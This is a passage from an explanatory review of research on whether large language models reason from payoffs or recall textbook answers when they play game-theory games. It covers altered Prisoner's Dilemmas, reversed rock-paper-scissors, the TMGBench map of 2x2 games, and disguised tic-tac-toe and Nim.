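| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 12% | 7% | 72% | 67% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7% | 8% | 16% | 17% |

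The first four models earned the highest possible scores in the Stag Hunt, but they had already cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their scores rose from 64 to 96 because cooperation now earned 6 points instead of 4. The results therefore don't show the successful shift from defection to cooperation that Georgousis and colleagues see in them. A model that always cooperated with a cooperative partner, without reading the payoffs, would have scored just as well.

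Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking responded most clearly to the payoffs. It rarely cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma under either set of labels, but it cooperated in about 70% of rounds in the Stag Hunt, where the payoffs make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. One of the two Stag Hunt versions kept the words "cooperate" and "defect", so the words alone can't explain the change. The model used the payoffs, but it may have used them to calculate its best responses, or only to recognize a Stag Hunt by their order and recall the textbook answer.

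The researchers rate this model as less stable than Claude Sonnet 3.7 and suggest that extra reasoning led to "overthinking". That judgment depends on treating a high joint score as the goal. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of unknown length, steady cooperation and steady defection can both be equilibria. How a model's play changes is therefore better evidence of whether it uses the payoffs than its total score is. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4 did better with thinking than without.

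DeepSeek R1's results are harder to interpret. It defected most of the time in both games, as a model reciting "always defect" would. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, so we can't tell from these games whether DeepSeek R1 was reciting or predicting that the other player would defect.

The averages also can't show how much individual games differed. In one Stag Hunt version, Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking played a copy of itself, with both prompted to move immediately. It averaged 84.4 points with a standard deviation of 25.9, figures that four games at 96 and one at 38 would give. This looks more like full coordination in most games and almost none in one than the partial coordination that Georgousis and colleagues infer from intermediate scores. With five games per pairing, one early defection can change the average a lot.

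### What the scripted opponents add

The equilibrium opponent always defects in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, and most models quickly learned to defect against it. The main exception was Mistral Large, which cooperated in about half the rounds when asked for an immediate move. It earned 24.2 points, but would have earned 32 by always defecting.

In the Stag Hunt, the same opponent seems to have played the mixed equilibrium, cooperating one third of the time. Many models scored well above 32 against it, which would be impossible if it always defected. Against this mix, cooperating and defecting both earn an average of 2⅔ points per round, or about 43 over the game, so the scores don't measure how well a model played. Georgousis and colleagues write that the new payoffs made this opponent harder for models to understand, but it no longer followed a fixed pattern, and a model that cooperated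 with it was bound to fall behind in some rounds.

The cycling opponent is a better test because it alternates between cooperating and defecting. In the standard game, a model doesn't need to notice the pattern, since defecting is best in every round and earns 64 points in total. In the Stag Hunt, a model does best by matching the opponent's move, which also earns 64. Always cooperating would earn 56, and always defecting would earn 48.

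No model came close to 64 in the Stag Hunt. The best average was 58, and most were between 45 and 55, so many models would have done better by cooperating every time. The models may have failed to combine the new payoffs with a simple prediction. But they didn't know they were playing a script, and some may have cooperated hoping to persuade the opponent to do the same, which would have been worth 6 points per round.

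### Rock-Paper-Scissors with a bigger prize

When paper's win over rock in rock-paper-scissors is worth 3 points, players in equilibrium choose scissors three fifths of the time. Georgousis and colleagues report that many models still chose the three moves about equally often, but they infer this partly from total scores near zero, which can't support that conclusion.

When a model plays an identical copy of itself, one copy's gain is the other's loss and neither has an advantage, so each must average zero in the long run. This is true whether both play the new equilibrium, play each move a third of the time, or always play rock. DeepSeek R1 averaged −10.4 points against an identical copy in the altered game. The gap from zero can only be chance, and it shows how noisy an average of five games is.

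Scores against the equilibrium opponent are no more informative, because every move earns an average of zero against its mix of moves. A player can beat the cycling opponent without considering the changed payoffs, because it only needs to predict the next move and play what beats it, and paper beats rock whether the win is worth 1 point or 3.

Models scored more against the cycling opponent when the stake was higher. With voting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking went from 21 of a possible 24 points to 35 of a possible 40, and both scores are seven eighths of the maximum. Breaking even over the first three rounds and then winning the other 21 would produce both scores, so the higher one is not evidence that the model changed its play.

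The share of each move would show whether the models were playing the new equilibrium or the textbook answer. Over 24 rounds, a player at the new equilibrium would choose scissors about 14 times, while a player using the textbook answer would choose it about 8 times. The researchers describe the models' play as close to uniform, but their tables don't give these shares, so readers can't check whether it's true.

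Voting creates another problem in this game. Suppose a model has found the right mix and chooses scissors 60% of the time. If the researchers sample five answers and play the most common one, breaking ties at random, the model will play scissors about 77% of the time. Voting is useful when there is one correct answer, but it distorts a strategy that depends on being unpredictable.

### Reversing which move beats which

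The best evidence of recall comes from the label change in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The prompt stated the reversed rules, which change the right response to a predictable opponent but not the equilibrium. The table shows average points against the cycling opponent. Winning every round would earn 24 points, and playing at random would average zero.

| Model | Standard rules, immediate move | Reversed rules, immediate move | Standard rules, step by step | Reversed rules, step by step |
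|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 6.0 | −4.4 | 3.8 | −9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13.6 | −12.4 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, thinking | 19.6 | 2.2 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.2 | −2.6 | 19.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 19.2 | −7.2 | 19.8 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | −7.4 | 12.4 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | −7.4 | 19.0 | −8.2 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8 | −12.4 | −1.0 | −6.2 |

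When asked for an immediate move, all eight configurations scored above zero on average under the standard rules, and seven of them scored below zero under the reversed rules. The negative scores suggest that the models were predicting the opponent's move and then playing what would normally beat it, which now loses. If the new rules had only confused them, their scores should have fallen toward zero. Some of the averages are noisy, but so many are unlikely to have changed sign by chance.

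Mistral Large is an extreme example. With voting and the immediate-move prompt, it won all 24 rounds in both of its standard games. When the researchers reversed the rules and also raised the stake, it lost all 24 rounds in both games, scoring −40 in each. In every one of those rounds, it chose the move that would have won under the standard rules. Luck must have played some part, since no player can predict the opponent's first move, and there were only two games of each kind.

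The reversed rules lowered scores much less against the opponent that counters the model's most frequent move, where seven of the eight configurations still averaged between 5 and 11 points. So the models didn't follow the old rules in every situation.

Step-by-step prompts helped some models a great deal. Claude Sonnet 3.7 went from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 18.4, almost as much as under the standard rules, and Claude Sonnet 4 also recovered most of its score. The same prompt did little for Claude Sonnet 3.5, DeepSeek R1 or Llama 3.3. Some models can evidently apply a new rule as well as the familiar one, and the prompt can affect which one they use.

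Thinking mode had less consistent effects. With the immediate-move prompt and reversed rules, it raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's score from −12.4 to 2.2 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from −2.6 to −7.2. The paper lists a limit of 50 output tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. That would leave almost no room for written reasoning, so it isn't clear how much the models reasoned with thinking mode on or off.

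*Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, an older study, also found that asking for reasoning doesn't always help. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B on Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Every model showed at least one systematic bias, related to the position of the options, the payoffs or the type of behavior. Performance fell when the game's setup didn't match a model's biases, and it fell most for GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. Chain-of-thought prompts reduced the biases in three models but made them worse in GPT-4 Turbo.

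These biases also make recall harder to diagnose. A model that prefers whichever action comes first may play an altered game badly without remembering anything about the original. The reversed Rock-Paper-Scissors game is more convincing evidence of recall because a model following the old rules would make a particular error, losing to a predictable opponent, and the models tested made it. Those models are all well behind today's best, so while the result shows how to detect recitation, it doesn't show how often current models recite.

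## How well do models play across every kind of two-by-two game?

The tests described so far altered two or three famous games, and training data may include both those games and their obvious variations. Games in which two players have two actions each come in few enough kinds that researchers can test every one.

### The map of two-by-two games

To count the kinds, we ignore the size of the payoffs and keep only their order. Each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), without ties. Each player can do this in 4! = 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible payoff tables.

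Some of these tables describe the same game. Listing "defect" before "cooperate" swaps two rows without changing anyone's choices, and the same is true of swapping columns. Each game therefore appears in four tables, which leaves 576 ÷ 4 = 144 distinct games.

If it also doesn't matter who is Player 1, the number falls to 78. Of these, 12 are symmetric, meaning that both players face the same choice, and 66 are not, according to *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023). Each asymmetric game appears twice among the 144, once for each choice of Player 1, so 12 + 2 × 66 = 144. Anatol Rapoport and Melvyn Guyer published the count of 78 in 1966. Williams found that there are nearly two billion games with three actions per player, too many to test exhaustively.

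In 2005, David Robinson and David Goforth arranged the 144 games in a 12 × 12 grid, which they called a periodic table. Neighbors in the grid differ by a swap of two adjacent ranks. As *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* (2010) explains, this also sorts the games by properties such as their numbers of dominant actions and equilibria. For example, start from the Prisoner's Dilemma and swap Player 1's two best outcomes:

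| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Making the same swap for Player 2 would complete the change to a Stag Hunt. In this halfway game, Player 1 would prefer to cooperate if Player 2 did. But defection is still dominant for Player 2, so Player 1 should expect Player 2 to defect and do the same. Most games on the map are like this one and have no common name for a model to recognize.

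### Three quarters of the map has an easy solution

We can find the number of pure equilibria in each game by first checking for dominant actions. Player 1 has one if the same row gives the higher payoff in both columns. The four possible combinations of better rows are equally common among the 24 rankings, and two of them have the same row in both columns. So each player has a dominant action in half of all games, and neither has one in a quarter of them, or 36.

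In the other 108 games, at least one player has a dominant action. The other player has only one best response to it, so each game has exactly one pure equilibrium.

In the 36 games without a dominant action, each player's best response depends on what the other does. If each player's actions are numbered 1 and 2, each player wants either to match the other's number or to avoid matching it. In 18 of these games, both want to match or both want to avoid it, so there are two pure equilibria, as in Stag Hunt. In the other 18, one wants to match and the other doesn't, so there is no pure equilibrium, as in matching pennies.

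A model that has learned only "find a dominant action, then best-respond to it" can therefore solve 75% of the map.

### TMGBench: naming the equilibria

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TMGBench* from all 144 games. They gave each model a table of ranks, told it to act as a spectator watching two players who each wanted to maximize their own payoff, and asked for the most likely combinations of actions. The right answer was a list of the pure equilibria, which could be empty. They posed each game four times, for 576 answers per model, and counted only exact matches, so a model that found one of two equilibria got no credit.

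Guessing one cell at random would score 18.75% on average. A model that solved every game with one equilibrium and no others would score 75%, and one that also solved one of the two smaller groups would score 87.5%. The table shows the models' accuracy when they answered directly and when Wang and colleagues asked for a chain of thought.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
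| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 54% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 15% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 80% |
| gpt-4o | 52% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 93% | 93% |
| deepseek-reasoner | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 99% |

Models like gpt-4o-mini and Gemma 3 did much better when they wrote out the steps, and no better than random guessing when they didn't. They evidently had a usable method but could not apply it in a single step. The last three are reasoning-trained models, and a later section examines how much of their advantage comes from that training. Qwen3-32B got only five of its 576 direct answers wrong. Models from early 2025 score so high that the plain tables are no longer useful for telling strong models apart.

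The overall score can hide large weaknesses. The next table breaks down three models' chain-of-thought scores by the number of pure equilibria.

| Model | No equilibrium | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 35% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 89% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8% | 66% | 25% |

gpt-4o's overall score of 80% is only five points above what the dominant-action method would earn by itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same overall score but did well on games with no equilibrium and badly on games with two. Wang and colleagues tried asking models to reason from each player's perspective in turn. This raised Claude's score on two-equilibrium games from 18% to 47% but lowered its score on games without one from 86% to 68%. No model improved on all three groups.

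### One wrong answer in detail

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models treat the two players alike. Every asymmetric game has a twin with the roles reversed, so a model's answers to a game and its twin should mirror each other. For each cell, the researchers took the difference between how often the model named that cell and how often it named the matching cell in the twin, then averaged the squared differences. By this measure, gpt-4o's asymmetry was 28% with direct answers and 8% with a chain of thought, and Qwen3-32B's was below 1%. A model that always answered "no equilibrium" would score zero, so a low score doesn't mean the answers are correct.

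The measure did reveal an odd habit in gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini. In games with no pure equilibrium, they tended to name two diagonally opposite cells, and which diagonal they chose depended on which player had which role. Reversing the order of the players in the prompt did not remove the habit. An answer from gpt-4o-mini suggests a cause. The game was:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 3, 1 | 1, 4 |
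| **A2** | 2, 3 | 4, 2 |

The model found all four best responses correctly. It then named (A1, B2) and (A2, B1) as equilibria. These are the two cells where Player B is playing a best response, but in both of them Player A would gain by switching. In the twin game, the model again named exactly the cells where Player B was playing a best response. So it used the payoffs it was given but went wrong at the last step, where it should have checked both players. If these answers are typical, the error comes from faulty reasoning and has little to do with recall.

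The answer key also has a problem in these games. If we treat the ranks as points, the mixed equilibrium of this game has Player A choosing A2 three quarters of the time and Player B choosing B1 three quarters of the time. The combination (A2, B1) then occurs with probability 9/16, so it is the most likely, but the key requires an empty list. In a template for a harder version of the test, Wang and colleagues tell models to give an empty list when all combinations are equally likely, which isn't the case here. A model that worked out the mixed equilibrium could therefore lose credit.

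### Could a model have memorized the map?

A model that had learned only the famous games could not score 99%. Most of those games are symmetric, and the 12 symmetric games make up 8% of the map. gpt-4o answered correctly 92% of the time on the 108 games with one equilibrium, most of which have no common name.

Still, models may have seen these games in training, since there are only 576 tables and researchers have published catalogs of the games. Wang and colleagues checked for this by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. It was between 8 and 10 for the plain tables, which they consider too high for memorized text. But they measured it only in Llama and older Qwen models, not in the three models that scored highest. A table can also be new to a model while its pattern is familiar. Wang and colleagues accept that famous games may be easier for models,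 and regard this as a legitimate use of prior knowledge. That is reasonable for measuring how often models are right, but it leaves open how they reached their answers.

### The same games as stories

For each game, Wang and colleagues had gpt-4o write five stories with that game's payoffs, on subjects such as business, law and transport. People checked the 720 stories, most of which are 250 to 400 words long.

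Several models did worse on the stories, including o3-mini, gpt-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 3. On games with no equilibrium, Claude's score fell from 86% on the plain tables to less than a quarter of that on the stories. Its scores also varied a lot from one story to another.

Some of the loss may come from the stories. The example in the paper is a Prisoner's Dilemma between Sarah, who owns a small coffee shop, and Mark, who owns a large chain. According to the payoff table, if Sarah keeps her prices steady, she does better when Mark expands into her area than when he stays away. This is implausible, and the list of Sarah's preferences printed with the story ranks the two outcomes the other way around. This changes the solution. With the table's payoffs, Sarah should lower her prices whatever Mark does, but with the list's payoffs she should keep them steady, because staying away is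 Mark's dominant action.

The story's main text follows the table and gives the ranks in parentheses, so a model can do well by extracting the numbers and ignoring the plot, while one that uses common sense about coffee shops may go wrong. We can't tell from one example how many of the 720 stories have such flaws, but they make the drop in scores weaker evidence that models fail to reason in realistic settings.

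### Several games at once

Wang and colleagues also gave four models sets of 3, 5 or 10 story games, either one after another or all together. A model passed only if it solved every game in the set, and pass rates fell as the sets grew. o3-mini did best but sometimes failed, and gpt-4o did very badly.

The pass rates would have fallen even if the models handled each game as well as before. A model with a 93% chance of solving each game, independently of the others, will get all ten right about half the time, and one with an 80% chance will do so about one time in nine. The lower pass rates therefore don't show that models lose track of long tasks. The researchers ran each setup only 20 times, so a single run moves a score by five percentage points.

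In another version, a choice in one game could rule out an action in a second, more important game. To succeed, a model sometimes had to accept a worse result in the first game to do better in the second. The models did reasonably well, though Wang and colleagues tested only pairs of games.

### Choosing a move

A spectator has to consider both players to name an equilibrium, but a participant can often choose a move with less analysis. An experiment in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) illustrates this. Four models each played all 144 games once as a participant. Three were older models that answered immediately (Qwen2.5-72B, its instruction-tuned version and Llama-3.1-70B), and the fourth, GPT-OSS-120B, was trained to reason.

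The researchers defined one preferred action for every game. If the player had a dominant action, that was the preferred one. Otherwise, it was the player's action in the only pure equilibrium or, if there were two, in the one that was better for both players. If none of these existed, it was the action with the best worst-case payoff. The models chose the preferred action 71% to 89% of the time, and GPT-OSS played closest to equilibrium.

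Those rates are about what a simple rule achieves while ignoring the other player's payoffs. The rule picks the action with the higher average payoff, as if the other player were tossing a coin, and breaks ties at random. It finds the player's own dominant action in all 72 games where the player has one. In the 36 games where only the other player has a dominant action, it picks the right response half the time. Over the whole map, it picks the preferred action in about 79% of games, compared with 71% and 73% for the two Qwen models.

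The three older models played much like this. Ferraz and colleagues found that their choices closely followed the average payoffs, and that when the averages favored neither action, they chose the preferred action about half the time. GPT-OSS's choices fitted a player who expects the opponent to play this way and responds accordingly. The older models were using the payoffs, which counts against pure recall, but they weren't reasoning fully strategically because they mostly didn't work out what the other player would do.

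The results in games with two equilibria support this. Two players who both toss coins will reach an equilibrium half the time. When Ferraz and colleagues paired each older model's choices in the two roles, the choices formed an equilibrium in only 17% to 33% of cases. GPT-OSS reached 44% to 56%, about the same as people in an earlier experiment on these games and no better than coin tosses. Coordinating without communication is hard, so these results don't necessarily show a failure of reasoning.

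### Ten rounds instead of one

Players can learn to coordinate when they play a game repeatedly. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models play the 144 games against each other for ten rounds each. They scored each model by dividing the points it earned by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favor.

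GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.85. Its scores ranged from 0.76 in "second-best" games, where both players do better by settling for their second choice, to 0.99 in "win–win" games, where one outcome suits both. It scored 0.87 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family. The highest realistic score differs from game to game, so these figures don't show which games GPT-4 understood best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the researchers used, a player earns 10 for defecting against a cooperator and 5 when both defect. Two players who always followed the equilibrium would each score only 0.5, so a high score requires an opponent who cooperates.

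In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after a single defection it never cooperated again, even with a partner that cooperated in every later round. This strategy is defensible in a game of known length. However, GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue. Both matter in the theory of repeated games, so GPT-4 seems to have followed a fixed habit instead of calculating what future rounds were worth.

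GPT-4 had a different problem in Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. If their choices match, the player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, both get nothing. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a script that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite and averaged 5 points per round, when taking turns would have earned it 8.5.

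GPT-4 could work out what its partner would do but didn't use this unless asked. When the researchers asked it to predict the script's next move, it predicted correctly from the fifth round on. When they asked it to predict before choosing its own move, it began to take turns. In an experiment with 195 people, the same prompt increased coordination between GPT-4 and the participants and raised the participants' scores in this game. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

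### What a map of ranks leaves out

TMGBench treats every game without a pure equilibrium the same way, and it uses only the rank order of the payoffs. But the size of the payoffs determines the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium and can change which action is better in a Stag Hunt. A model could get a perfect score on TMGBench without being able to work out those probabilities or adjust its choice in a Stag Hunt to the size of the payoffs.

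In November 2026, Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested recent models on this missing part, using a version of matching pennies with a variable prize. The payoffs are multiples of a base amount of money:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

As in Silva's altered matching pennies, a bigger prize for Player 1 changes only Player 2's equilibrium mix. In equilibrium, Player 1 chooses top with probability 1/2 whatever *k* is, and Player 2 chooses left with probability 1/*k*. Raising *k* from 4 to 8 doesn't change the order of either player's payoffs, but it lowers the probability of left from 1/4 to 1/8.

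Foster tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models. When they reasoned before answering as Player 1 with *k* = 8, all six chose top at least 95% of the time. In a well-known 2001 experiment with the same payoff ratios, 96% of people chose top. As Player 2, Luna chose left 34% of the time when *k* was 4 and 23% when *k* was 8, a change in the right direction but too small.

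The models weren't reciting "half and half", and at least some of them could calculate the equilibrium. In the sample of written reasoning that Foster read, the models calculated the correct probabilities and then argued for a single action in all 16 replies from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 from Haiku as Player 2. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it should be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

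That isn't necessarily a bad choice. Foster's prompt described a single round and didn't ask for an equilibrium. Top and bottom have the same average payoff against an opponent at equilibrium. Against Luna's play as Player 2 with *k* = 8, top yields about 2.6 times the base amount, compared with 1.8 times for bottom. The habit becomes a disadvantage when an opponent can predict it.

Foster then offered the models a random-number tool. Haiku and Luna used it in most of their decisions, and an opponent who had studied their play could no longer reliably gain from doing so. Against the other four models, such an opponent could still earn an estimated 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of its decisions when *k* was 2, but in only 7% with the larger prizes, where it mostly kept choosing top as Player 1.

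## Do models still play well when a familiar game is disguised?

A disguised game has the same strategic structure as a familiar game but is described in an unfamiliar way. A model that works from the rules should play both versions equally well, while one that relies on recognizing the game should play worse when it fails to recognize it. Some disguises only swap the action labels, but others go much further, such as the stories in *TMGBench*.

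### Four dilemmas and five cover stories

An early test came from Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*. They combined four games with five stories and gave each of the 20 combinations to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 300 times. The stories were a diplomatic summit, a meeting between two chief executives, a negotiation over environmental policy, a talk between colleagues competing for promotion, and a chat between friends. The actions were always "C" (cooperate) and "D" (defect), and the same four payoffs appeared in every game, in different places:

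| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperating alone | Defecting alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

In Snowdrift, the best response is to do the opposite of what the other player does.

GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the story than on the game. In the story about colleagues, its rate of defection did not differ significantly between any two of the games. When Lorè and Heydari asked it why it had defected in Prisoner's Delight, where cooperation is the dominant strategy, it wrote that 2 points was more than 3.

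GPT-4 responded to the payoffs but treated the games as two groups. Except in the story about friends, it mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, and mostly cooperated in the other two games. Lorè and Heydari conclude that it could not fully tell the games apart. In the few explanations they asked for, GPT-4 tended to describe every game as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

GPT-4's choices are better than this suggests. If the other player's chance of cooperating is above one sixth, defecting yields more on average in Snowdrift, and cooperating yields more in Stag Hunt. A player who knew nothing about the other and assumed even odds would therefore sort the four games as GPT-4 did. But so would a player who simply went after the payoff of 10, so the results can't show how much reasoning GPT-4 did.

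The wrong name doesn't seem to have determined GPT-4's moves either. In one explanation, it called a Stag Hunt "a classic example of the prisoner's dilemma" but chose to cooperate because both players could earn 10. If it had been reciting the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma, it would have defected.

The story about friends had a much larger effect. Judging by the charts in Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, it raised GPT-4's cooperation in Snowdrift from 0% in the business story to 99%, and Llama 2's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 3% to 91%. But it also changed the stated goal. The executives had to earn the largest profit for their firm, while the friends had to choose what was "most beneficial for your friendship". The payoff prompt then asked both groups for the highest score. A player who valued the friendship could reasonably cooperate, so the story may have changed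 the game itself. With no story, models in *GT-HarmBench* chose the equilibrium in an average of 91% of 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas.

### Tic-tac-toe as a game of sums

A game with an exact solution avoids arguments about goals. In August 2026, Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested nine models on tic-tac-toe and four disguised versions:

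- **Hidden:** the ordinary board, with B and W in place of X and O and no mention of the game's name.
- **Sum to 15:** players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins.
- **Sum to 30:** the same game with 5 added to every number, so the players choose from 6 to 14.
- **River:** players claim jump lengths from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that exactly cross a river of width 15 wins.

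The sum games don't look like tic-tac-toe, but they are the same game. We can see this by writing the numbers 1 to 9 in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

The square's eight lines are the only sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 that add up to 15. Claiming a number in one game is therefore the same as marking its cell in the other, and three numbers win exactly when their cells form a line. A player who holds 2 and 7 threatens to win by taking 6, just as a player with two marks in the top row threatens to complete it.

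Adding 5 to every number adds 15 to every set of three, so the same sets win with a total of 30. The player making the threat now holds 7 and 12, so the opponent has to take 11. The river story changes only what the numbers stand for.

Each model played 100 games of each version against a program that never makes a mistake, and moved first in half of them. Tic-tac-toe is a draw if both players play perfectly. Rada and Lisý counted a move as optimal if a perfect player could have made it, and left out positions where every move was equally good. The table shows the share of optimal moves.

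| Model | Ordinary | Hidden | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 87.1% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 77.9% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 92.3% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 98.6% | 72.1% |
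| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 93.7% | 95.9% |

No model did worse when the game was disguised as picking three numbers that sum to 15, and most did better. Rada and Lisý suggest this is because the magic square is a well-known puzzle. But four models also did better on the less familiar version with a sum of 30 than on the ordinary board, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Adding three numbers may be easier for these models than finding lines in a grid written as text.

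Rada and Lisý describe performance as largely unchanged by the disguises. This fits five of the nine models, but the percentages understate the decline in the other four. Against a perfect opponent, one wrong move loses the game, and the moves after it aren't counted because every option then loses, so each defeat contains only one counted error. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 9 of its 100 ordinary games. It scored 70.3% in the river version, which, given the width of the published confidence interval, implies about 58 games lost or forfeited. Qwen 3.5 also went from 10 defeats to losing more than half its games. GPT-OSS's lost or forfeited games rose from 20 to about 43 in the sum-to-30 version.

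### Did the models know it was tic-tac-toe?

If a model plays by remembering tic-tac-toe positions, it first has to realize that it is playing tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý therefore checked how often the summaries of the models' reasoning mentioned the game by name:

| Model | Hidden | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 83% | 93% | 42% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 92% | 26% | 19% |
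| GPT-OSS 120B | 94% | 95% | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 36% | 59% | 58% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 83% | 41% | 76% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 100% | 100% | 63% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 58% | 44% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 99% | 83% | 98% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 91% | 28% | 76% |

They argue that if the models' mistakes came from faulty memories of tic-tac-toe, play should get worse as recognition falls. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in only 26% of its summaries for the sum-to-30 version, and 99.1% of its moves were optimal. In the river version, recognition fell to 19%, but they judge that play fell much less steeply. They conclude that the models' mistakes come mainly from faulty reasoning during the game rather than faulty recall.

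A model can recognize a game without naming it, and Rada and Lisý describe their rates as lower bounds. Results on the hidden version suggest that these rates can be far too low. That version is tic-tac-toe on the usual board with different letters, yet GPT-5.4 named the game in only 49% of summaries and GPT-5 mini in 36%. GPT-5.4 probably recognized the game more often than it named it.

The objection is weaker against the paper's main example. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game almost every time it saw the board, so when it didn't name the game in the sum-to-30 version, it probably often hadn't recognized it. It also made only about two errors in all its games of that version, so it must have played almost perfectly when it didn't name the game. This is good evidence that one small model could play well without recognizing the famous game it was playing.

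Comparing how steeply the two rates fell gives weaker evidence, because recognition can fall to zero while even random play produces some optimal moves. For example, four of the eight possible replies to a center opening hold the draw. Between the sum to 30 and the river version, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's recognition fell by only 7 points, while its optimal moves fell by 29. Something about the river story hurt its play, and the small drop in recognition is unlikely to explain it.

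Other models' results fit the recall explanation better. GPT-5 nano, GPT-OSS and GLM-5.2 all named the game much less often in the sum to 30 than in the sum to 15, and all three played worse. The larger numbers may also have made the sums harder. One could separate these explanations by comparing a model's moves when it did and didn't name the game within the same version, but Rada and Lisý report only the totals.

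The models also wrote more when the disguise was harder. GPT-5.4 averaged 807 output tokens per move on the ordinary board and 3,588 in the river version, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went from 2,245 to 8,825. Rada and Lisý attribute the increase to the effort of turning the new rules into a position the model can play. That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out recall, because a model could translate the numbers back into a board and then remember the right move. Even then, it would have had to work out the connection from the rules, which a model that only matched names and pictures couldn't do.

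On the ordinary board, Rada and Lisý also tested GPT-OSS against a weaker opponent, which chooses moves by simulating many random games and sometimes makes mistakes. GPT-OSS drew 68 games against it, compared with 80 against the perfect opponent. They suggest that the mistakes led to unusual positions that rarely appear in training data, which points toward recall. But GPT-OSS also lost fewer games to the weaker opponent (9 versus 12). It drew less often because illegal or unreadable moves ended 23 games instead of 8, so the unusual positions seem to have disrupted its ability to give valid moves more than its strategy.

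### Nim and Connect Four

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of stones from one pile. In the version that Rada and Lisý used, the piles start with 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones, and whoever takes the last stone loses.

A short calculation solves this game. In binary, the piles are 001, 011, 101 and 111. Every column contains an even number of ones, so the player to move loses against perfect play. Any move leaves at least one column with an odd number of ones, and the opponent can then make every column even again. The rule changes only near the end, when a player who can leave only piles of one stone should leave an odd number of them.

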